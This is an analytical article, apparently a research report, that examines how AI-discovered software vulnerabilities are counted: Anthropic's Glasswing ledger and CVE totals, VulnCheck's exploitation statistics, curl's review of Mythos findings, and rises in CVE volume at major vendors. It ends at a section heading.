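The 733 identifiers are 230 CVE numbers and 503 GHSAs. The 230 CVE numbers equal 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, but this percentage doesn't measure Claude's accuracy. Most candidates have no CVE number because nobody has reviewed them yet, or because the maintainers haven't received a report, haven't fixed the bug or don't want an advisory.

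The candidates row covered only Mythos Preview in May, but by November it also covered other Claude models. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-F8AZ7X04 · wireshark/wireshark* attributes a finding to Opus 4.6. It would therefore be wrong to credit Mythos Preview with all 14,947 extra candidates. The Opus 4.6 attribution is more specific than the CVE credits that VulnCheck collected, none of which gave a model version.

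The row for direct reports also changed. In May, Anthropic labeled these as reports that maintainers had asked for, but by November it gave such requests as only one reason for skipping the outside check. Over the same period, the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Maintainers may be more likely to ignore reports they didn't ask for, or they may not have acknowledged the newest ones yet.

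The last row changed the most. Anthropic reported in May that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE number or a GHSA. The 733 includes identifiers for unpatched flaws and counts a finding twice if it has both kinds. Going from 88 to 733 looks like more than eightfold growth, but it's unclear how much of that came from the new definition. Anthropic no longer publishes the number of patched flaws that have an identifier, so outsiders can't extend the old series.

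### Why so few patches?

The small number of patches in the May figures bothered some readers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it.

Anthropic had given three reasons. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days Anthropic allows maintainers before it publishes. It was probably missing some patches, because projects don't always announce them and it relies on Claude to look for the rest. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

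The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, 967 would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real number could be somewhat lower, because some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Presumably this average covers only bugs that had been patched, so it doesn't show how long the others will take.

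Findings also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers' queue. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after that review. Some of the rest will be duplicates or bugs that aren't worth reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it lacks the capacity to report.

### Two identifiers for one flaw, and two flaws in one finding

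Wireshark is a program for inspecting network traffic. Claude found a flaw in it that a malformed file could trigger, and Anthropic lists the flaw as ANT-2026-Y5M37QY4. The flaw has both a CVE number, CVE-2026-15165, and a GitHub identifier, GHSA-3q2h-7599-7r76, so it counts twice toward the 733.

Wireshark's advisory, *TLS ECH decryption crash* (2026), gives the flaw another number and credits "Claude and Ada Logics". It lists the CVE number but not the GHSA. GitHub probably created the GHSA automatically, since it copies NVD entries into its advisory database without checking them. If so, the GHSA isn't evidence that a second person looked at the flaw.

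The FreeBSD finding, ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9, also has two identifiers, but it describes two flaws, which Nicholas Carlini reported in one email. One is a use-after-free in the code that detaches a program from its terminal. The other is in the code that restricts access to memory, where the kernel can treat a gigabyte of a user's data as its own tables of memory addresses. An attacker with an ordinary account could combine the two to take over the machine.

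FreeBSD published a separate advisory for each flaw on 21 April. *Kernel use-after-free bug in the TIOCNOTTY handler* (2026) covers CVE-2026-5398, and *Missing large page handling in pmap_pkru_update_range()* (2026) covers CVE-2026-6386. Separating them follows the CVE Program's advice, since a developer could fix either flaw without fixing the other. The ledger has one entry for both because Anthropic counts by report.

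| | Findings | Flaws | CVE numbers | GHSAs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wireshark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FreeBSD | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Depending on the unit, these two cases add two, three or four to a tally.

Three other findings on Anthropic's CVE list have two CVE numbers each. They are in wolfSSL, the industrial communication library open62541 and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. The list includes no reason for this, so each second number could refer to a second flaw or be a mistake.

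FreeRDP has the worst overlap. Three of its GHSAs each appear next to the same three findings, which makes nine pairs. Adding up the advisories finding by finding would give nine instead of three.

The public lists on 2 November had 95 CVE numbers and 63 GHSAs. These 158 identifiers cover 98 findings, 55 of which have both a CVE number and a GHSA. If the unpublished identifiers overlap to the same extent, all 733 identifiers cover just under 600 findings. This is a rough guess, because GHSAs make up a much larger share of the unpublished identifiers. GitHub assigns a GHSA while an advisory is still a private draft, so some of the unpublished GHSAs may be for reports that the maintainers will reject.

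### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is the 6,009 confirmed findings divided by the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed. The confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings in Larkview and confirms 94. Of these, 15 are already known, and the maintainers decline to fix another 20. The true-positive rate is 94%, but the maintainers have learned of only 59 new flaws that they want to fix.

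Anthropic's reason for the definition is that the firms decide before the maintainers do. That seems fair for judging whether Claude reports bugs that don't exist, but Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of how much the reports help.

The rate also covers only one candidate in six. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high-severity, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Nobody knows whether the same share of the other candidates are real bugs, so 94.2% of 37,966, or nearly 36,000, is not a reliable estimate of the total.

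The rate also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly, which it warns may include false positives. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports. This is hard to reconcile with the dashboard, where nearly two-thirds of reports skipped the outside check. Anthropic's staff may have looked at some of them, but in May the company called its direct reports "unvetted".

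### The November correction

Anthropic's running totals of all reports, direct reports and reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell between 2 October and 2 November. Anthropic explained that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. It marked them as duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

For example, Claude might find Larkview's width bug once by crashing the program and again by reading the code. If Anthropic sent the maintainers both findings, they would have added two to the old total but only one to the new total.

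Anthropic didn't say how many findings it removed. The number must be larger than the fall in the totals, because any new reports in October would have raised those totals. The duplicates probably came mostly from direct reports, since the total for reports after outside review isn't among the three that fell. An outside firm that reproduces each bug has a good chance of noticing a duplicate.

Correcting for duplicates makes the total a better measure of flaws but a worse measure of the maintainers' workload, because someone still had to read each duplicate report. The correction may also have missed some duplicates. Matching CVE numbers would reveal some of them, but the great majority of reported findings don't have one.

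On the site's page for a single finding, "duplicate" instead means that the bug was already known or that someone else had reported it separately. The correction didn't concern these cases, and they still count as true positives.

### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck criticised the ledger in June and again in September. Anthropic has since dealt with some of his complaints.

Garrity's complaint about missing CVE numbers is largely out of date. In June, he found CVE numbers for only 14 of the published findings, although all of them had one. His example was a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, whose GitHub advisory gave the number CVE-2026-26980. Anthropic's list now includes that number and CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw he had noticed was missing. But the Ghost flaw now has a different finding number, possibly because editing a finding's details creates a new entry.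 Anyone who combined the June and November ledgers could therefore count the flaw twice.

Garrity also complained that the ledger and dashboard totals didn't match. In June, the ledger showed 27 fixed findings while the dashboard showed 88 advisories. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Much of this gap is probably deliberate, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so the ledger should lag behind.

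He found another mismatch in September that a delay doesn't explain. Anthropic's CVE list had 70 entries and its GHSA list had 49, while the ledger had 82 and 77. All of these were already public. Repeated pairs like FreeRDP's could account for some of the difference, but the glossary doesn't show whether they do.

Anthropic now updates the ledger more often. It made no updates between late May and late August, but has since made one at the start of October and another at the start of November. Garrity also complained that the reveal dates are misleading, and that complaint still seems justified. The FreeBSD finding with two flaws has a reveal date of 2 June, but a week later Garrity wrote that nothing had been added since the launch.

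He also found the deadlines confusing, and ten findings had already passed the 90-day limit in June. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The new policy is stricter but not much clearer, because it still allows extensions, and Anthropic still promises details as soon as there is a patch while advising a 30-day wait before publishing them in full.

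In September, the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, more than the 202 fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the true-positive rate. But according to the glossary, Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. This weakens Garrity's argument, because the totals don't separate these corrections from retractions.

Garrity's objection about severity remains unanswered. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity asked for the measurements behind the ratings, which Anthropic still doesn't publish. It does publish a comparison with the outside firms, which gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Agreement was much lower for findings Claude rated "critical", where the firms accepted 170 of 302 ratings, or 56%.

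Even so, the firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings high or critical. Anthropic's April claim that it had found thousands of serious flaws now looks more plausible than it did when VulnCheck could find only one CVE.

### How curl's maintainers judged the findings

The outside firms work for Anthropic, so their verdicts should be compared with those of a project that doesn't. curl, a tool and library for transferring data, has more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes the results he received from someone who had access to the model and used it to scan the code.

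The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity and planned to publish as a CVE. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The team classed the fifth as "just a bug".

The model itself had confirmed the findings by checking each one against the code a second time. Garrity cited curl as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, but that rate is for findings that an outside firm has reproduced, so the curl results are better evidence about unreviewed findings. Five findings is a tiny sample, but four failures would have been extremely unlikely if each finding had a 94% chance of being a real vulnerability.

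curl was also a hard target. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos had to look for whatever these tools had missed. A ranking by number of CVEs would put it far behind them, partly because it went last.

Stenberg allowed for this but still saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools, and he called the excitement about it mainly marketing. He praised the rest of the report, which described about twenty other bugs clearly and with hardly any false positives. None of those bugs would appear in a count of CVEs.

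### Counting merged fixes instead

Trail of Bits passes some of Claude's findings on to maintainers for Anthropic. It also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which pairs Trail of Bits engineers and OpenAI's models with open-source maintainers. After one week, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announced hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public bug reports across 19 projects.

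The project now has a dashboard too, with no total for CVEs. Trail of Bits gives these figures for 70 codebases:

| Status | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reported and confirmed | 1,357 |
| Fix proposed but not yet merged | 213 |
| Fix merged into the project's code | 466 |
| **Potential bugs reported** | **2,036** |

The first three rows add up exactly to the total, so "reported and confirmed" seems to mean everything without a fix. The total includes reports closed during triage, the first round of checking, so some of the 1,357 are probably not confirmed.

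The 466 merged fixes are better evidence because a maintainer had to accept each change and anyone can read it in the project's public code. The count also includes useful fixes that would never get a CVE number, so it isn't a count of security flaws. One entry concerns a link on the Python website's error page, and another the versions of some testing tools.

Merged fixes can also contain repeats. Scapy, a tool for building and reading network packets, has four entries about PostgreSQL database traffic stopping a capture. Their titles are so similar that they may all describe one bug, although three are rated medium severity and one is rated high. The entries share no identifier, so a reader would have to compare the code changes to find out.

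## The list of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities and how many were exploited

Counts of CVEs and merged fixes don't show whether attackers ever use the flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked a list of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Fourteen of them, or 1.3%, were in the catalogue. Garrity wrote that this was close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and that the data didn't suggest attackers were more likely to exploit flaws found with AI.

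The exploitation rates for AI-found flaws and for other flaws measure different things, and a fairer comparison puts the rate for AI-found flaws somewhat higher. News sites repeated the original result within days. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported that flaws found with AI were "no more or less likely" to be exploited than others.

### Two lists joined together

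Half of the source material was Garrity's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, which had grown since he counted 40 in April. The rest came from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which launched while he was keeping that list. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISLE, describes Berkeley's list as a daily, multi-vendor census of CVEs attributed to agentic systems. Agentic systems are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, usually with tools.

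Garrity doesn't explain how Berkeley decides that an AI system found a flaw, so readers can't tell whether a sentence in the finder's blog post is enough, or how much of the work the AI must have done. He also calls the combined list "AI-assisted", which is a broader category than "agentic". Heelan's Linux flaw would be a borderline case, because o3 only answered prompts and had no tools.

Berkeley's list must have supplied most of the entries. Garrity counts 126 published CVEs from Anthropic, so if those were all the Anthropic entries he used, at least 935 of the 1,061 came from Berkeley. Many of those may be AISLE's, since Simecek and colleagues report that the company's own list had 287 CVEs in July.

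Garrity wrote that he "consolidated" the two lists, but not whether he removed the flaws that appeared in both. There were probably some, because a census of many vendors would be expected to include Anthropic. Duplicates would have little effect on the exploitation rate but more on the total. If all 126 were repeats, the list would have 935 different flaws, so the rate would be 1.5% (14 of 935) and the total of 1,061 would be 13% too high.

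The catalogue also defines "exploited" broadly. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security that the catalogue includes everything on CISA's list and is two or three times as long. Evidence of exploitation can be a single attack by a government, a botnet that has broken into thousands of machines, or an attempt against a computer that researchers put online as bait. VulnCheck saw attackers use four of the 14 flaws against its own bait computers.

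### Why 1.3% and 1.4% aren't comparable

The 1.3% is a share of one group of flaws. The rate for all vulnerabilities, 1.4%, is the number of KEVs that VulnCheck added in the half-year, 495, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period, which must have been roughly 35,000. Many of the 495 were much older than that. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the PDF version of the report, gives their ages when evidence of exploitation appeared:

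| Time since the CVE record came out | KEVs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (exploited on or before that day) | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |
| **Total** | **495** | **100%** |

At least 148 of the exploited flaws therefore weren't among the 35,000 new ones. Garrity acknowledged on the podcast that the ratio isn't a cohort analysis, which would follow one group of flaws over time.

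His figures give a rough estimate of what a cohort analysis would find. About 200 of the 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year, or 0.6%, were added to the catalogue within 31 days. The true share by the end of June must be higher, because attackers took longer to exploit some of the others. But it can't be much above 1.0%, even if every KEV in the first three rows of the table was published in 2026. At those rates, a list of 1,061 flaws would include six to ten exploited ones, fewer than the 14 Garrity found.

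The difference could be due to chance. The AI list includes only 14 exploited vulnerabilities, so the 95% confidence interval for its exploitation rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. This range includes 1.0% but not 0.6%. Attackers might exploit AI-found flaws slightly less often than other new flaws, or nearly four times as often.

A day after VulnCheck's report, the security company Securin published the opposite conclusion. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026) found that attackers had exploited four of 185 AI-found CVEs, or 2.2%, compared with 208 of the 40,323 CVEs published in 2026, or 0.5%. Verma concluded that AI-found CVEs were 4.2 times as likely to be on Securin's list of exploited flaws.

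With only four cases, the 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.8% to 5.4%. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the AI group (185 and 186) and the share of memory-corruption flaws in it (50.1% and 57.7%). Verma's baseline is still the better one because it counts exploited flaws within a fixed group.

The two companies' findings on AI hardly conflict, since their confidence intervals overlap widely. The companies reached opposite conclusions mainly because Garrity compared his figure with 1.4% and Verma compared his with 0.5%.

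Verma also found public exploits for 15.6% of the AI-found CVEs, but only 4.1% of all CVEs from 2026. The AI-found rate may be higher partly because AI systems often build a working attack to confirm a flaw, so the finder already has an exploit to publish.

### Flaws that haven't had time

Exploitation often comes months after publication. For the KEVs that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median delay was 80 days. The large AI bug-hunting efforts began late in that period. Glasswing started in April, and two similar efforts, Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, followed in May, according to CyberScoop. A flaw published in June could easily be added to the catalogue after Garrity did his count.

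CVE-2026-26980 is a flaw in Ghost, a program for running blogs and news sites, that lets a visitor read a site's whole database, including a key that gives control of the site. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, an Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 February 2026, after a language model found it and he checked it himself. Ghost released a patch the next day. MITRE published the CVE record, *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), on 20 February.

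Intertec Systems' *CVE-2026-26980 Ghost Exploited to Hijack 700+ Sites for ClickFix Attacks* dates the first observed exploitation of the flaw to 7 May, 80 days after the patch. A count of exploited vulnerabilities at the end of April would therefore not have included it. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reported that by the end of May, researchers at the Chinese security company Qianxin had identified more than 700 affected domains, including those of universities and financial companies.

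The 1.3% will therefore probably rise, as will the rate for other recent CVEs. The delay distorts the comparison only if the AI-found flaws are newer or older than the rest. They are probably newer on average, because AI discovery increased sharply in the spring. But CyberScoop describes all 1,061 as identified "during the first six months of the year", which doesn't establish when they were published, and the Berkeley list may include flaws from 2025.

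### Flaws that someone chose to credit

The confidence interval also assumes that the 1,061 are a random sample of AI-found flaws, but each is on the list because somebody said publicly that AI helped find it.

This affects which software is on the list. A third of the KEVs from the half-year were in content management systems, such as WordPress and its plugins. When VulnCheck counted Anthropic's credits in April, 37 of the 40 were for Firefox and the encryption library wolfSSL. If attackers prefer WordPress plugins to encryption libraries, a list full of encryption flaws will have a low exploitation rate no matter who found them. A fair test would compare each AI-found flaw with others published in the same product at about the same time, but 14 exploited flaws are too few for that.

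Publicity could instead raise the list's exploitation rate. When attackers exploit a flaw, journalists and researchers look more closely at how it was found, and they may learn that the finder used AI. Flaws that attackers ignore get less of this scrutiny, so many that were found with AI would stay off the list.

### Is "80% Claude" an AI discovery?

VulnCheck's PDF names 11 products affected by the 14 exploited flaws, including Windows, the Linux kernel, Ghost and Apache ActiveMQ. The ActiveMQ flaw is almost certainly CVE-2026-34197, which Naveen Sunkavally found with Claude, because VulnCheck said in May that it had been exploited. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the server and had been in the code for 13 years.

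In *10 Minutes with Claude*, a post for the security company Horizon3.ai, Sunkavally (2026) says he always has Claude take a first look at source code and gives it a running copy of the software to test its ideas on. In this case, Claude needed just a couple of basic prompts to connect several features that were dangerous only in combination. It did in 10 minutes what he thought would have taken him a week. He called the result "80% Claude".

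A tally can't include 0.8 of a flaw, so its author has to decide whether this one belongs:

- A tally of flaws whose advisory names an AI tool would leave it out, because Apache ActiveMQ credits only Sunkavally and his company.
- A tally of flaws that AI found without human help would also leave it out, since Sunkavally chose the target and wrote the prompts.
- A tally of all flaws found with any help from AI would include it. It should then also include every exploited flaw whose finder used a chatbot and never mentioned it, but nobody knows how many there are.

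These decisions matter because only 14 of the flaws were exploited. If a stricter definition removed four of those and few of the others, the exploitation rate would fall from 1.3% to 0.9%. Adding or removing four unexploited flaws would leave it at 1.3%.

The case is also weak evidence that finding a flaw with AI makes it more dangerous. Sunkavally reported this flaw on 22 March 2026, and ActiveMQ released a fixed version eight days later. On 7 April, the day the CVE record came out, he published a post that included a working attack. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 16 April, according to SC Media. The catalogue already listed two earlier ActiveMQ flaws, so attackers plainly knew the product well. They would probably have used this flaw if Sunkavally had found it by hand and published the same post.

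### Where the 126 CVEs came from

Garrity separately contrasted the 23,019 candidates that Anthropic had announced in May with 126 published CVEs. He wrote that the CVEs came from "those findings", but many of them almost certainly did not.

He said on the podcast that he had collected about 85 flaws from CVE records, advisories and credits before Anthropic opened its ledger, and then added the few in the ledger that he didn't already have. The 126 therefore appears to be his running total of everything credited to Anthropic. It would include the 22 Firefox flaws from February, which Anthropic found while testing Opus 4.6. The 23,019 candidates, by contrast, all came from Mythos Preview.

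The ledger couldn't have supplied most of the 126 either, because it still showed only the 27 fixed findings that Garrity had counted in June. Some of the other CVEs may be for candidates still undisclosed in the ledger, but an outsider had no way to match them.

Dividing the 126 CVEs by the 23,019 candidates gives 0.5%, but this isn't a success rate. Some of the CVEs don't belong to the candidates, and most of the candidates hadn't reached maintainers yet, so they could hardly have had CVE numbers, however good they were.

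The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) made a further mistake by treating the 126 CVEs as part of the 1,611 entries then in the ledger. That would make the share 7.8%, or 14 times the figure from the comparison with 23,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) repeated the comparison with 23,000.

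Garrity found that attackers had exploited one of the 126, the Ghost flaw. He attributed the flaw's discovery to Glasswing, but Anthropic reported the flaw seven weeks before it announced the project. One exploited flaw in 126 is also close to the expected number at an exploitation rate of 0.6% to 1.0%.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · tryghost/ghost* (2026) shows that the company's ledger had two entries for the Ghost flaw, which the company later merged. The merge explains why the flaw's finding number changed after June.

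### Overhyped, or working as intended?

Garrity concluded that the data so far, including the stalled ledger, suggested that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But he also wrote that the impact was "real but modest", that evidence of exploitation often appears late, and that the rate might rise as more people get access to powerful models.

The ledger was always weak evidence for the conclusion, because the flaws may exist even if a company is slow to publish them. Anthropic has also updated the ledger since.

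A low exploitation rate could mean that AI discovery is working. The Next Web argues that when a software maker finds and patches a flaw, attackers never reach it. Garrity partly agrees, since he thinks giving defenders powerful models will probably help them more than it helps attackers. If the aim is to fix flaws before anyone attacks, ideally none of the flaws on his list would be exploited.

The share of these vulnerabilities that were exploited doesn't show whether important flaws were fixed in time or whether AI mostly found flaws that no attacker would bother with, because either would keep the share low.

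One way to tell them apart is to ask whether attackers could have found the same flaws. Simecek and colleagues gave ten small, cheap models the code behind 95 of AISLE's CVEs. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. An attacker could afford to do this too, which suggests fixing these flaws early has some value. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, and an attacker would first have to work that out. The test also doesn't show that anyone would want to exploit the flaws.

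The Ghost case is a reason to be cautious about the optimistic reading. Ghost's developers patched the flaw within a day, but attackers still broke into hundreds of sites whose owners hadn't installed the update.

The list also doesn't address the biggest worry about AI and hacking, which is that attackers will use AI to find flaws themselves. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it and ask for credit. If a defender later notices the attack, the CVE record will probably credit the defender.

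Garrity's other figures are more relevant here because they cover all exploited flaws. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 a year earlier. That doesn't look like a surge in AI-driven attacks. But the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity suspects that attackers are moving faster, though he also mentions better detection. The rapid growth in new CVEs could also lower the median, since it gives attackers more new flaws to choose from.

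### Evidence since July

Garrity returned to Anthropic's ledger in September but didn't update the figures of 14 and 1,061. He found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the AI discovery didn't affect when those flaws were fixed.

At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that half of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. That makes them attractive to attackers but doesn't mean anyone has used them.

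*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. VulnCheck had reported growth of only 10% over the previous six months. The two companies use different evidence and may have compared different periods, so the figures don't necessarily contradict each other. But anyone who cites VulnCheck's figure as proof that exploitation is flat should mention Google's.

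In the most careful test so far, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large US organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get it. Mosk didn't use credits, but counted all the vulnerabilities each firm disclosed, whoever found them, and gave each vulnerability the same one-month window for exploitation to appear. This removes two of the main problems with the 1.3% figure.

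The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The drop was mainly in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before they are made public. Mosk takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview helped defenders find flaws before attackers did.

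The result is strong evidence against the fear that publishing so many extra flaws would help attackers, at least in the first month. It is weaker evidence that the model prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves automatically. Prevention should eventually reduce the number of exploited flaws, though a small drop would be hard to detect when exploitation is so rare.

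Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk checked the result against large firms elsewhere and found a similar fall over three months in the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited. The data show when firms released fixes but not when customers installed them, and installation was the step that failed with Ghost.

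## Inferring AI's share from the rise in CVE numbers

Mosk's method counts every disclosed flaw, credited or not. A cruder version needs no comparison group. It subtracts the number of CVEs published before capable models arrived from the number published afterwards and attributes the difference to AI.

*Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17,223 CVE records published in November 2026, up from a monthly average of just under 4,000 in 2025. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2 November 2026), Schneier quoted another person's calculation that 3% of all critical bugs in history "have been found in the last month", and agreed that it was a new world. But the calculation doesn't separate AI's discoveries from anyone else's.

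### Flaws that makers find themselves

A major advantage of counting all CVEs, rather than credits, is that the total includes flaws software makers find in their own code. When a company's engineers run a model on its code and fix the flaws it finds, there is no outside researcher to credit, so the CVE record may name no finder, or only a staff team, as with Mozilla's grouped CVEs.

These flaws could be a large part of the total. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) says the company found a greater share of May's flaws itself than in previous months. Microsoft leaves credits out of its CVE records, so a search of those records would not show this change.

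An advisory can also credit the wrong finder. At a July 2026 CVE Program forum on AI-enabled discovery, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies sometimes find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of the same flaw months later. If the company hasn't yet published the flaw, its advisory might credit the outsider, even though the company's own model found it first.

Williams also said that AI tools are finding flaws in code that companies haven't released yet. A flaw fixed before release normally gets no CVE number, so even a count of all CVEs would miss it.

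### Epoch AI's 21 organisations

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Epoch AI (2026), which counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, the Linux kernel project and OpenSSL. It chose well-known organisations to avoid unreliable submissions. In June 2026, the 21 organisations published more than 3.5 times as many of these CVEs as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

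In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) put June's total at around 1,550 and July's at around 2,500, about five times the earlier record. The multiple for June fell to just over three because that record had risen from roughly 440 to roughly 490. CNAs and others add and change severity scores after publication, so the counts for past months keep changing slightly.

The rise looks much smaller across all CNAs. According to Epoch AI's dataset, CNAs published 2,926 serious flaws in March 2026, the highest monthly total before the announcement. They published 4,125 in June and 5,421 in July, 1.4 and 1.9 times the March total.

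The 21 organisations published at most about 490 of March's serious flaws, which leaves at least about 2,400 from everyone else. Everyone else published about 2,600 in June and 2,900 in July, so at least four-fifths of the growth since March came from the 21 organisations.

That fits the AI explanation quite well. Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* names organisations that took part in Glasswing, including at least ten of Epoch's 21. These companies and projects also have the money, or the donors, to run expensive models on a lot of code. But the pattern would look similar if the announcement had simply frightened large software makers into searching harder by every available method.

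A few software makers also dominate the total. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the kernel project, posting as gregkh, counted 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026, 1,752 for Google and 843 for Microsoft. No other named maker reached 500. A change in how one or two of these three work could therefore shift the overall CVE count.

### Rises at single suppliers

Garrity compared CVE numbers for individual suppliers in the year up to mid-May 2026 with the same part of 2025. If nothing but AI had changed, AI's share of the 2026 total would be the rise divided by the rise plus 100%:

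| Source of the CVEs | Rise | Largest share the rise could explain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chrome | 563% | 85% |
| GitHub | 476% | 83% |
| VMware | 181% | 64% |
| Apache | 170% | 63% |
| Mozilla | 157% | 61% |
| HPE | 132% | 57% |
| F5 | 114% | 53% |

The largest percentage increases often start from small numbers. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives the counts for January to April. Chrome went from 52 CVEs to 252, a rise of 385%. The Linux kernel rose only 27%, from 804 to 1,022, but added slightly more records than Chrome (218 compared with 200).

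The size of a rise in CVEs also does not reliably indicate how much AI is known to have been used. Palo Alto Networks said it had spent more than a month searching its products with Mythos Preview and two other frontier models, and its CVE count rose 37%. Chrome's count rose far more, but Garrity found no confirmation of which tools were involved. He suspects a mixture of Mythos Preview and Google's own models, which is plausible because Google confirmed that it was part of Glasswing.

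Mozilla's own breakdown of April's security fixes provides a check on this method. It implies that AI found about four in five of the bugs fixed. The 61% in the table is lower, perhaps because Mozilla groups many AI-found bugs under a few CVE numbers. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but the comparison suggests that CVE volume can understate AI's share as well as exaggerate it.

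### Microsoft's record July

On 14 July, Microsoft released fixes for at least 570 flaws, almost three times the record it had set in June. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the company attributed its growing totals to discoveries aided by AI.

It is hard to say exactly how many flaws Microsoft's July patch release covered. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* gives Microsoft's count as 622. iTnews' *Microsoft's July security patch fest brings on the 'bug apocalypse'* (2026) reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme, got 621 and said that how to count "this mess" was anyone's guess.

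Microsoft's browser, Edge, adds to the confusion because it is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome. The Next Web lists another 428 Chromium flaws for July, while iTnews lists 480. Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reported that June's headline figure of 200 left out 360 browser flaws. Leaving them out makes sense because adding Microsoft's browser fixes to Google's would count many flaws twice.

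Microsoft had also stopped listing the Chromium flaws one by one. In July, it replaced the itemised list of its own flaws with a summary table, according to The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. Each flaw still has a separate advisory, but the change makes the total harder for outsiders to check.

Microsoft's explanation deserves some weight. The company knows who found each flaw, and it had warned customers that its use of AI agents would bring more updates, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Patches 570 CVEs in Record Patch Tuesday* noted. But Microsoft also sells AI, and crediting its AI with finding 600 flaws is more flattering to the company than most other explanations.

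Microsoft's note in May was more cautious. The company wrote that the number of reports had been climbing for several years and that the increase was "not driven by any one model or any one change". It also mentioned better automation and more outside researchers. Microsoft gave no figure for AI's share in either May or July.

### If nothing else changed

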